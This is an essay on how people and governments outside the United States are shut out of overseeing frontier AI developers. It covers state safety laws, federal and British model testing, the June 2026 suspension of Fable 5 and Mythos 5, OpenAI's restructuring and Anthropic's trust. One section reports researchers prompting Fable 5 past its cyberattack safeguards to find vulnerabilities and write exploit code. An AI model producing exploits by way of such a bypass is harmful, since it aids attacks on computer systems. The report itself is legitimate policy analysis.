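# How people and governments outside the United States are excluded from overseeing frontier AI developers, and how they could gain a voice

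## Who oversees frontier AI developers and who is left out

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of these companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and most of the rest are Chinese. The people who use their products, label their training data or could be harmed by their failures live all over the world. Each company answers first to its home state, the country whose law binds it directly. The people of any other country are a foreign public, whether or not they use the company's products. The dispute over oversight is about who may inspect, question, sue or stop these developers, and whether foreign publics should have any role.

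Most people who have used generative AI live outside the United States. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026), a study of AI governance in 135 countries, puts the share of the world's population that has used it at 53%. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even if every American had used it, they would make up less than 8% of users. The 53% covers tools from any maker, so it includes Chinese users of Chinese models. But even if China's entire population is subtracted from the total, close to nine in ten of the remaining users live outside the United States.

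AI development is far more concentrated than AI use. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that the computing power, data and expertise needed for development are mainly in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, with China as the notable exception, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. China holds far more AI patents than the United States (69.7% compared with 14.2%), but a patent count is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model.

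### Five powers, and the idea of a third player

Oversight of a developer consists of five powers, and a person or agency can have one without the others. The first is getting information from the developer, from a published safety plan to a confidential accident report. The second is testing the model, ideally before release, so that the tester doesn't have to rely on the developer's account. The third is being consulted before a decision, with no guarantee about the outcome. The fourth is making a complaint that starts an investigation or a lawsuit. The fifth is penalizing the developer by fining it or making it stop. An agency that can issue fines but can't get evidence will seldom issue them, and a reader in Jakarta who downloads a safety plan has only the first power.

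In most theories of business regulation, an agency holds these powers and deals with the firm without a third party. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues for including one. When the same inspector deals with the same firm year after year, the two learn to cooperate, and cooperation often works better than constant prosecution. But this familiarity also lets the firm win the inspector over, which scholars call capture, or bribe the inspector. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors and narrow their discretion, which destroys the cooperation along with the corruption.

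Their way out is tripartism, in which a public-interest group (a non-profit organisation that claims to act for the people a company affects) joins the agency and the firm as a full third player. The group gets three rights:

- access, for itself and all its members, to all the information the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute.

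With these powers the group can punish a firm directly, or punish a regulator who lets a firm off, which makes it harder for firms to capture the regulator. A firm can also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to keep the group's seat contestable, so that rival groups with the same information could accuse the holder of selling out and take its place, rather than to add another guardian above it. They described the group's job as to "contest" the public interest and avoided the word "represent". A trade union could hold the seat, and for a law on the quality of cars, perhaps even the trade association of car rental firms could. They say their case is purely theoretical.

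Of the five powers, the three rights cover information, consultation, complaint and a route to penalties, but not testing. A group with access to the regulator's files can see any test results the regulator has, but it has no right to run its own tests, which is a serious gap for frontier models.

Foreign publics do not appear in the scheme. In its simplest version, the state or a council of groups picks the one group that gets the seat. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Tripartism* (1991), the article behind the book's chapter, has a footnote on whether excluding the other groups is legitimate, and it discusses two remedies that other scholars had proposed. Political parties could name their preferred groups in their election platforms, or every citizen could receive a voucher to direct public money to a group, with the seats going to the groups that collect the most. Both remedies count only citizens,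 so a nurse in Nairobi would have no say in either. The book also assumes that nearly every business statute will have a suitable group, because somebody must have pushed for the statute. People who had no part in lobbying the California or New York legislature do not get a group that way. Still, a legislature could give the three rights to a Kenyan or Brazilian organisation, since none of them is inherently national.

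### Who holds the powers in late 2026

No American legislature has given any group, foreign or domestic, the three rights with respect to frontier developers.

| Power | Who holds it over American developers | Access for a foreign public |
|---|---|---|
| Getting information | California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries; New York and Illinois offices join it in January 2027 | Published safety plans and model reports; redacted Illinois audits from 2028; New York may forward reports to "other governmental entities" |
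| Testing models | A federal centre and the UK AI Security Institute, both by agreement with the companies | None by right; British officials test because the companies let them |
| Being consulted | Federal and state officials choose whom to hear | Written comments where an agency invites them; no seat |
| Bringing a complaint | Anyone may report an incident to the state offices or complain to the Federal Trade Commission | The same, but no office has to act on it |
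| Imposing a penalty | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission | None; an ordinary lawsuit for damages remains possible |

Most of the binding duties come from state laws. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act took its final form in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Both the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

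All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put the heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference among the three laws.

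As worded, the three definitions of catastrophic risk cover people abroad, because none limits where victims live. They describe a risk of death or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or of more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes control. If a model gave expert help to a group that released a pathogen in Lagos and killed 60 people, the developer would have to report the incident to California authorities, just as it would if the victims were Californians. However, this interpretation relies on the definitions not mentioning location, and no court has confirmed it.

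Two limits in the three laws matter more to people abroad than to Americans. All three exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk. If American forces or intelligence agencies used a frontier model in an operation that was lawful under American law, the resulting harm would not count, and the people harmed would most likely be foreigners. The threshold of fifty people also excludes smaller and more common harms, such as when a system wrongly refuses loans to applicants in Dhaka one at a time.

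**May they receive the reports?** California and Illinois officials may pass incident reports to their own legislature and governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. That list excludes the Nigerian government, even after the attack in Lagos. In New York, the office that runs the law may send reports at its discretion to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include a foreign regulator, though nobody has tested that reading. All three laws also require a developer to warn an appropriate authority "with jurisdiction" within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that phrase does not limit the warning to American authorities.

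The public gets much less. Incident reports are exempt from the states' freedom-of-information laws, so the public sees only an annual summary with the details anonymised and aggregated. Anyone in the world can read the safety plans and model reports that developers post online, though developers may redact them to protect trade secrets or American national security. From 2028 the Illinois audits will also be published, subject to the same redactions. The audits will probably be the best documents available to foreign readers, because the auditor works from the unredacted originals and is barred from having a financial stake in the developer, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

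People outside the United States can report an incident to the state offices, which accept reports from any "member of the public" regardless of residence. The offices must review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. Only the state attorney general can sue for a fine. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in the other two states it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Amendments to California's SB 53 lowered its maximum from $10 million, according to the Legislature's analysis.

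The New York and Illinois acts expressly bar private lawsuits brought under them. All three acts leave other laws in force, so an injured person abroad could still bring an ordinary negligence claim in an American court. That claim is less likely to be heard than an American's. Since the Supreme Court decided Piper Aircraft v. Reyno (1981), judges have given less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court, and they may dismiss the case in favour of a court elsewhere.

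California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who take their evidence to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes it to a regulator in Brussels or New Delhi. Amendments to the bill also removed protection for contractors, which employ most of the data workers who label and filter training material.

Americans also have limited power in this system. A Californian cannot read an incident report or sue for a fine under SB 53, but can vote for the Attorney General and for the legislators who wrote the law. SB 53 reserves seats for organised labour and public-interest advocates on a 14-member body that will plan a public computing cluster, but it creates no such seats for the oversight of developers.

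The law firm Crowell & Moring's commentary *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three states' laws bind effectively any major frontier developer in the world, because they apply to any model that users in those states can access. A developer in Paris or Hangzhou may therefore have to report to Illinois, while the French or Chinese public has no right to the information Illinois receives. Lawmakers quoted by Capitol News Illinois estimate that the three states hold about 40% of the American AI market and so set a national standard in practice. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill of July 2026 that would replace the state laws with one national standard.

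### Federal bodies and the British tester

Federal officials have closer access to the models than state officials do, through agreements with the developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government evaluate their models before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. A small centre in the Commerce Department does the testing. It was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings, as the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert noted.

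The process then became harder to follow from outside. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes President Trump's order of 2 June, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers before they release a model. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Americans and people abroad both lost access to published test results, which had been the only product of federal testing that a foreign public could use.

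The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has no AI-specific statute, but it can demand documents and bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. On paper, it offers foreigners more than the state laws do. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 confirmed that the agency may act on such practices in foreign commerce when material parts of the conduct happen in the United States, and that foreign victims may receive restitution. Someone in Manila can file a complaint, but the commissioners choose their cases and don't have to pursue it.

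Outside the United States, the main tester of frontier models is the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in 2023. Its staff examine American models, sometimes before release, and publish some of their findings, so people in other countries can learn things that the US government does not disclose. The institute needs the companies' consent for access and cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay its release. It also works for the British government, which people in countries such as Kenya and Indonesia do not elect.

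### What "Global South" covers and what it hides

Much of the writing on exclusion is about the Global South, meaning the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Some authors prefer "Global Majority". Okolo and Raji use that term for countries in those regions and the Caribbean that have been socioeconomically marginalised and whose people have been racialised as minorities.

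Neither term covers everyone outside the United States. Canadians and Germans, like Ghanaians, are foreign publics who cannot vote for California's Attorney General, but their countries have more power or resources to draw on. Germany belongs to the European Union, whose market gives its AI Act force, and Canada is one of the three Western countries where Okolo and Raji find the resources for AI development concentrated. The terms also group very different countries together. India is building substantial AI capabilities of its own, and China, which is usually counted as part of the South, is home to the strongest developers outside the United States.

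In an index by Adams and colleagues, where a country had an active framework for an area of AI policy, the framework was binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. The EU's AI Act alone accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the index's first edition. These figures cover governments' domestic rules up to September 2025. They do not measure how much power a government has over an American company, and a binding law in Peru may give its government very little.

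Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues in a foreword to the index that countries in the Global South lack bargaining power, because they have to regulate technologies that they depend on and cannot yet replace. Dhar doubts that they lack legal skill, since Peru has written one of the South's most comprehensive binding AI laws and Uruguay has given platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them.

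## The case for oversight by the United States alone

If a country needs bargaining power to regulate a developer, the United States has the most. American developers keep their headquarters and bank accounts there, and American courts can seize their property or jail an executive who defies an order. The European Union can fine these developers or close a large market to them, and Kenya can do much less, but neither can send an officer into a building in San Francisco to stop a training run.

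People who want the United States to oversee frontier AI developers, alone or with a few other states, start from that fact. They can hold this view and still value foreigners' lives as much as Americans'. A regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model may do more for a nurse in Nairobi than a council that includes Kenya but lacks that power.

### Why a few governments might be enough

The number of governments that must agree on how to handle a danger depends on where the danger comes from. A climate agreement needs nearly every country because they all emit carbon dioxide, but only a handful of countries have companies that can train a frontier model, and a deal between the United States and China would cover most of those companies. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed that the two governments had discussed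 a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, as Borenstein and Peltz report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026).

Small groups also find it easier to agree. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a small group, each member's share of the benefit is often large enough to make contributing worthwhile, and the members can see who isn't contributing. Larger groups also have more relationships to manage. Two states have one, five have ten, and the 193 members of the United Nations have 18,528. Suppose a rule needs every state's consent, and each state, deciding independently, has a 95% chance of giving it. The chance that all of them agree is about 77% for five states and about 1 in 20,000 for 193.

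That calculation exaggerates the difficulty, since most treaties take effect without unanimous consent and states copy one another. But a treaty that takes effect without every state may leave out the one country where a company is training a dangerous model, so on this view which states join matters much more than how many.

Rules written by a few states can also spread to others. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978 and later grew to 48 members. The Group of Seven rich democracies set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. The task force issued forty recommendations within a year, and more than 200 countries and territories have since committed to its standards,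 partly because banks become wary of any country it lists as deficient. Most of those countries had no part in writing the original recommendations, and India was still not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group half a century after its test. These precedents support the claim that small groups' rules spread, but not that the other countries affected gain a say in them.

The Trump administration hopes that American AI rules will spread abroad in the same way. Alexandra Seymour, an official in the Office of the National Cyber Director, promised "diplomacy efforts to promote American AI cybersecurity standards and norms", according to *U.S. wants to push its view of AI cybersecurity standards* (Starks, 2026). Safeguards can also spread faster than they would through diplomacy, because a company usually sells the same model everywhere, so a safeguard it builds to satisfy the U.S. government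 also reaches users in Lagos.

The need for secrecy is another argument for oversight by the United States alone. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, testers need to know how such attacks work, and governments keep much of that knowledge classified. The test results can be dangerous too, because a written demonstration of how to get past a model's safeguards also teaches others to do it. If an oversight body had to share its files with 193 governments, some of the likeliest attackers would have access to them.

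Secrecy is a better reason to limit oversight to a few countries than to limit it to one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that before the company released the model in June 2026, it had the UK AI Security Institute, the US government and several private testers attack the model's safeguards. If Britain can take part, it is hard to see why secrecy alone would rule out Japan or Canada.

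### What the American government says

The US government's position only partly overlaps with this argument. Its fullest statement is *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a speech President Trump's science adviser gave in New Delhi in February. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said. He argued that bureaucracy and centralized control would hold back adoption, and that rules aimed at speculative risks would protect the biggest companies from competition and cut developing countries off from the AI economy. He said governance "must be local" because people's needs differ from place to place.

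Kratsios offered the delegates "sovereign" AI instead. Their countries would buy American chips, data centres and models, with help from American lenders, and would own them and run them under their own laws.

Local governance in this sense would let India decide how people there use a model, but not what a company in San Francisco trains or releases. The speech leaves every country except the United States without a role in those decisions, and it doesn't propose that the United States oversee developers on other countries' behalf. The protections Kratsios mentions, including those for children, workers and intellectual property, are meant to give "the American people" confidence in AI, although by his count more than three quarters of the billion people on the leading American platforms log on from abroad.

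Other US statements leave room for cooperation among a small group of countries. At the United Nations in 2025, the US government called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive", but the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan backed "likeminded nations working together". In June 2026, a State Department official opposed global standards that Russia and China could shape but saw value in coordinating on some harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States also endorsed the Delhi Declaration, the closing text of the India summit. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation if it is voluntary and non-binding.

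Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and would monitor the technology through its own Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also likened AI safety advocates' warnings to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

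The next day Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, two of the largest American developers, asked the Security Council for international safeguards on their industry. Borenstein and Peltz report that Kratsios answered that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or to create a "new global governance structure". The United States was refusing these limits for other countries as well as for itself.

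This is the weak point in the case for American oversight, which needs a government that both has power and is willing to use it. In the same General Assembly speech, Trump promised not to "stifle growth" of the technology. Three months earlier, though, the US government had forced a frontier model off the market.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems) that block apparent requests for help with a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

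Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The US government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order, effective immediately, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for all customers. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown.

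The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's guide to the episode, says the legal instrument was an "is informed" notice under the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department uses such a notice to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first writing a general rule.

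**Was the order justified?** The government's letter gave no specifics. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other "countries of concern" would misuse powerful models, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post. Anthropic understood that the bypass was the immediate trigger, and by the evening of the order it had received only verbal evidence of it.

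Anthropic complied but argued that the bypass exposed minor vulnerabilities. It said that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants Congress to create a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

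Anthropic was defending its own product with its own tests, so its account calls for some skepticism. It also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre examined both the original and the revised safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department imposed the order to make up for weaknesses in safeguards that its own testers had rated highly. The government may have had other evidence, but members of the public, whether in Manila or Ohio, have no way to judge it.

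The government lifted the restrictions in stages, starting with American organisations. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government sent Anthropic a letter allowing it to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The same day, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting access to vetted partners, whose details it had given to the authorities.

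The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began returning to users worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also committed to giving government testers earlier access, warning quickly of serious bypasses, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and "strengthen America's leadership in AI", as quoted in GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

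### Speed, power and who they served

Supporters of American oversight see the episode as nearly proving their case. Three days after a launch, one letter took a leading model off the market worldwide, and within three weeks the government had a new safeguard and better access for its testers. The British institute had tested the same model but could not have ordered any of this. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Security Council didn't hold its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI until late September. As the argument predicts, the new safeguard, a classifier, also reached users in every country, though it blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

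But the order treated foreigners as the danger and wasn't meant to protect them. As written, it let every American citizen keep using both versions, so if Fable 5 could help a criminal attack a hospital in Lagos, an American criminal in Texas could have kept using it. People in Lagos were protected from that criminal only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were American citizens.

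The order was also far broader than the concern behind it. Officials were worried about military intelligence users in a few countries, but they barred about 96% of humanity, including British citizens, whose government had helped test the model. And if Anthropic's tests are right, the ban kept little from China, since a Chinese model could already do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do. That is a problem for the idea that a few governments are enough, because control over American companies contains a capability only while nobody else has it.

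People abroad got no warning, and nobody consulted them before or during the 18 days of the order. A company in Warsaw that had built Fable 5 into its software found out when the software stopped working. Anthropic names the US government and Amazon, but no foreign body, as its partners in reviewing the evidence. On 30 June, American institutions were already using Mythos 5 again, but Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its international Glasswing partners, who were also trying to defend computer systems.

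Americans also lost access without a hearing, and for most of them the suspension was as abrupt and as long as it was for people in Warsaw. But they could complain to their representatives in Congress, and the government had a domestic reason to end the shutdown quickly.

Americans may not share the inconvenience of the next order. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to identify which users are foreign nationals and prepare to block or reroute their access if another model comes under control. If developers build that capacity, an order could cut off only foreigners, which would remove much of the domestic pressure to lift it.

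The episode also tested the promise Kratsios had made in New Delhi four months earlier. AI may still be "sovereign" for a country that runs an openly downloadable model on its own machines, but Washington could abruptly cut off a country that rents access to a model on an American company's servers.

### States as trustees for foreigners

A supporter of American oversight could concede all this and still hold that the United States alone should oversee the developers, as long as it accepts a duty to people in other countries. The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti worked out such a duty for states in general in "Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity" (2013), which does not discuss AI.

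Benvenisti argues that the old idea of sovereignty suited states that lived like the owners of separate mansions, whereas today's states are more like families in a crowded apartment block. Each state's decisions affect its neighbours, who have no vote in them. If all people have equal moral worth, and if the division of the world into states is justified only as a way of serving them, then a government holds its power partly in trust for people outside its borders.

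The duties that follow are modest. A state has to consider foreigners' interests in decisions that affect them and give them a chance to be heard. It may still put its own citizens first, and it doesn't have to do what foreigners ask. But it should spare them a loss when it can do so without real sacrifice. These duties don't require a world government, so a supporter of American oversight can accept them without giving up American control.

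By this standard, the government could defend the first evening of the June suspension, because an emergency can excuse acting before hearing from those affected. The next two weeks are harder to defend, because officials had time to decide which American institutions should regain access to Mythos 5. They could also have published a general reason for the order and read letters from foreign hospitals or power companies. Officials had a reason to keep the Amazon technique secret, but receiving letters would not have revealed it.

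Some American procedures come close to meeting the standard, but they don't apply to an order like this one. When a federal agency writes an ordinary regulation, anyone in the world may comment on the draft, and courts expect the agency to answer significant comments. Congress exempted export controls from those requirements and from the usual kind of court review, which leaves challengers with little beyond constitutional claims. In a 2020 case about foreign aid groups, the Supreme Court held that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. A user in Warsaw therefore has almost no way to challenge an export order in an American court.

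The Commerce Department's own regulations are more generous as written, allowing anyone directly harmed by an export-control action, not only Americans, to appeal to a senior official within 45 days. It is unclear whether an affected company's customers could appeal too. The action normally stays in force during the appeal, so an 18-day suspension would probably end before the official ruled.

Hearing foreigners is different from weighing their interests, which American agencies mostly do not do. White House guidance from 2003, which President Trump ordered back into force in January 2025, tells agencies to focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents. If an agency chooses to study effects abroad, it reports them separately. One exception is a 1979 order by President Carter that required agencies to study the environmental effects abroad of some major projects, but it gave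 foreigners no right to sue if an agency ignored it.

The closest American example of Benvenisti's duty to listen comes from a dispute over shrimp imports. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. Its Appellate Body found in 1998 that American officials were refusing countries without giving them a formal chance to respond, written reasons or an appeal, which are much the same things that foreign users lacked in June 2026. The State Department then began telling countries of a likely refusal in advance so that they could respond. Listening to them took some time, but the United States was able to keep the ban. However, it changed its procedure only after an outside tribunal ruled against it, and that tribunal lost the ability to hear new appeals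 in December 2019, after the United States had blocked the appointment of its judges.

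## The case for American public-interest groups as stand-ins for everyone

The State Department began listening to shrimp exporters because their governments could take the United States to a tribunal. Nobody abroad can take a frontier developer to one, so much of the pressure has to come from people American companies, courts and officials find hard to ignore. Consumer groups, unions and AI-safety charities in the United States are the obvious candidates. They can meet with legislators, hire lawyers who know the California courts, and get advice from engineers who recently left a developer.

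Supporters of American oversight argue that a safeguard won in Washington also protects people in Dhaka. People who want formal seats for public-interest groups, along the lines of tripartism, can make the same argument. The group that wins the safeguard acts as a stand-in for people in Dhaka, holding a company to account on their behalf, though they may never have heard of the group, did not choose it and cannot remove it.

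### When acting for other people is justified

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein examines this kind of arrangement in *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007). The paper is about power in general and predates the dispute over AI. On the standard account, holding someone accountable means punishing them if they fail in their obligations without a good excuse. Weak people can't punish powerful people, so on that account they can't hold the powerful accountable. Since inequality is unlikely to disappear soon, Rubenstein considers a second-best form, "surrogate accountability", in which a third party punishes the powerful on behalf of people who can't do it themselves. The third party may also set the standards and gather the evidence.

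This justification depends on people abroad lacking their own means to punish AI companies. A hospital in Lagos can't punish a company in San Francisco, so today it needs an American group to act for it. It would need that group less if Nigeria could punish the company itself.

Rubenstein also argues that surrogate accountability is usually inferior to the standard kind and needs its own criteria. A stand-in may put as much pressure on a company as the victims would, but the victims don't get to decide what counts as a wrong or when to settle. If an American group dropped its case against a developer in exchange for better protection of children, a translator in Manila with a different complaint couldn't vote the group's leaders out.

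*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) describes two common answers to the question of who is entitled to hold the powerful to account: the people whom the powerful affect, and the people who entrusted them with power. An American group acting for Nigerians fits neither answer well, because the Nigerians are affected but aren't the ones acting, and the group never entrusted the developer with anything.

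### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI is a good test of stand-ins because it began in 2015 as a charity whose purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and members of the public usually can't sue them either. American states leave such suits mostly to their attorneys general. For OpenAI, the two who mattered were Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. Their states have about 40 million residents between them, or 0.5% of the people OpenAI is supposed to benefit.

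In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the charity's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. On 28 October 2025 it completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove those directors. It also received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth some $130 billion.

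Bonta and Jennings let the deal go ahead on conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The charity's safety committee kept its power to stop a release, and OpenAI has to tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance. Bonta also got OpenAI to commit to staying in California.

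In the same negotiation, California Attorney General Rob Bonta obtained a committee that can stop a dangerous release and a promise to keep the company's headquarters in California. The committee protects people in Jakarta as much as people in Oakland, but the headquarters promise does nothing for Jakarta. It was proper for Bonta to obtain both, because Californians elect him to look after their state.

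The groups that pressed the attorneys general were also American. The best organised was EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of mainly Californian non-profits that the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity helped lead. Public Citizen, a consumer group based in Washington, wrote to Bonta repeatedly. Its third letter, *California’s Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, argues that the business had come to control the charity, and cites the departure of OpenAI's safety leaders as evidence. In September 2025 Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject the restructuring outright, but neither did.

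People still take their arguments about OpenAI to the two attorneys general. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's suit over the company's abandoned promises because he had waited too long to bring it, and EyesOnOpenAI cited the case when it asked Bonta to investigate, ArcaMax reported. ArcaMax also reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent both attorneys general a letter accusing Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of colluding against the company.

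### Whom OpenAI consulted

While the attorneys general were examining the plan, OpenAI set up a commission to advise its charity. OpenAI wanted the charity to help organisations tackle "urgent global challenges". The four advisers were Dolores Huerta, a veteran labour and civil-rights organiser; Monica Lozano, a former media executive who had led an education foundation; Robert Ross, president of The California Endowment; and Jack Oliver, a political and financial adviser. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three California governors, convened the commission. The Decoder described the appointments as a response to criticism of OpenAI for becoming more commercial.

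Their report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), urged the charity to strengthen its independence and its commitment to safety. It also proposed a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would help non-profits use AI. The recommendations did not bind the company, but Newsday noted that the report gave people a framework for judging OpenAI later.

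OpenAI said the commission had drawn on more than 500 non-profits and community experts, who represented more than 7 million Americans. OpenAI then announced a $50 million fund for community organisations, open only to US-based charities. The first round gave $40.5 million to 208 of them.

It would be unfair to make too much of foreign groups' exclusion from the $50 million fund. Grants to foreign organisations take more paperwork, and the Foundation has also promised $25 billion for health research and for protection against AI's risks. That money isn't confined to the United States, and people abroad may benefit from any cure it pays for. But the $50 million fund was the part of the programme that let community groups decide what they needed, and foreign groups couldn't apply to it.

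### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no charity for an attorney general to supervise. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as OpenAI's business is. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce such a purpose, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A foreign investment fund could meet that threshold, but most people outside the United States could not.

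Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in place of an outside enforcer. The company describes it as an independent body of five trustees who have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect most of the board.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the trust lost its majority on Anthropic's board in practice. The trust fills four of the seven seats, but one of those had been empty since May. Its appointees therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive normally breaks ties. The trust also gets advance notice of certain decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The agreement that governs the trust was still secret in October 2026, so outsiders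 couldn't check who could dissolve it, or how.

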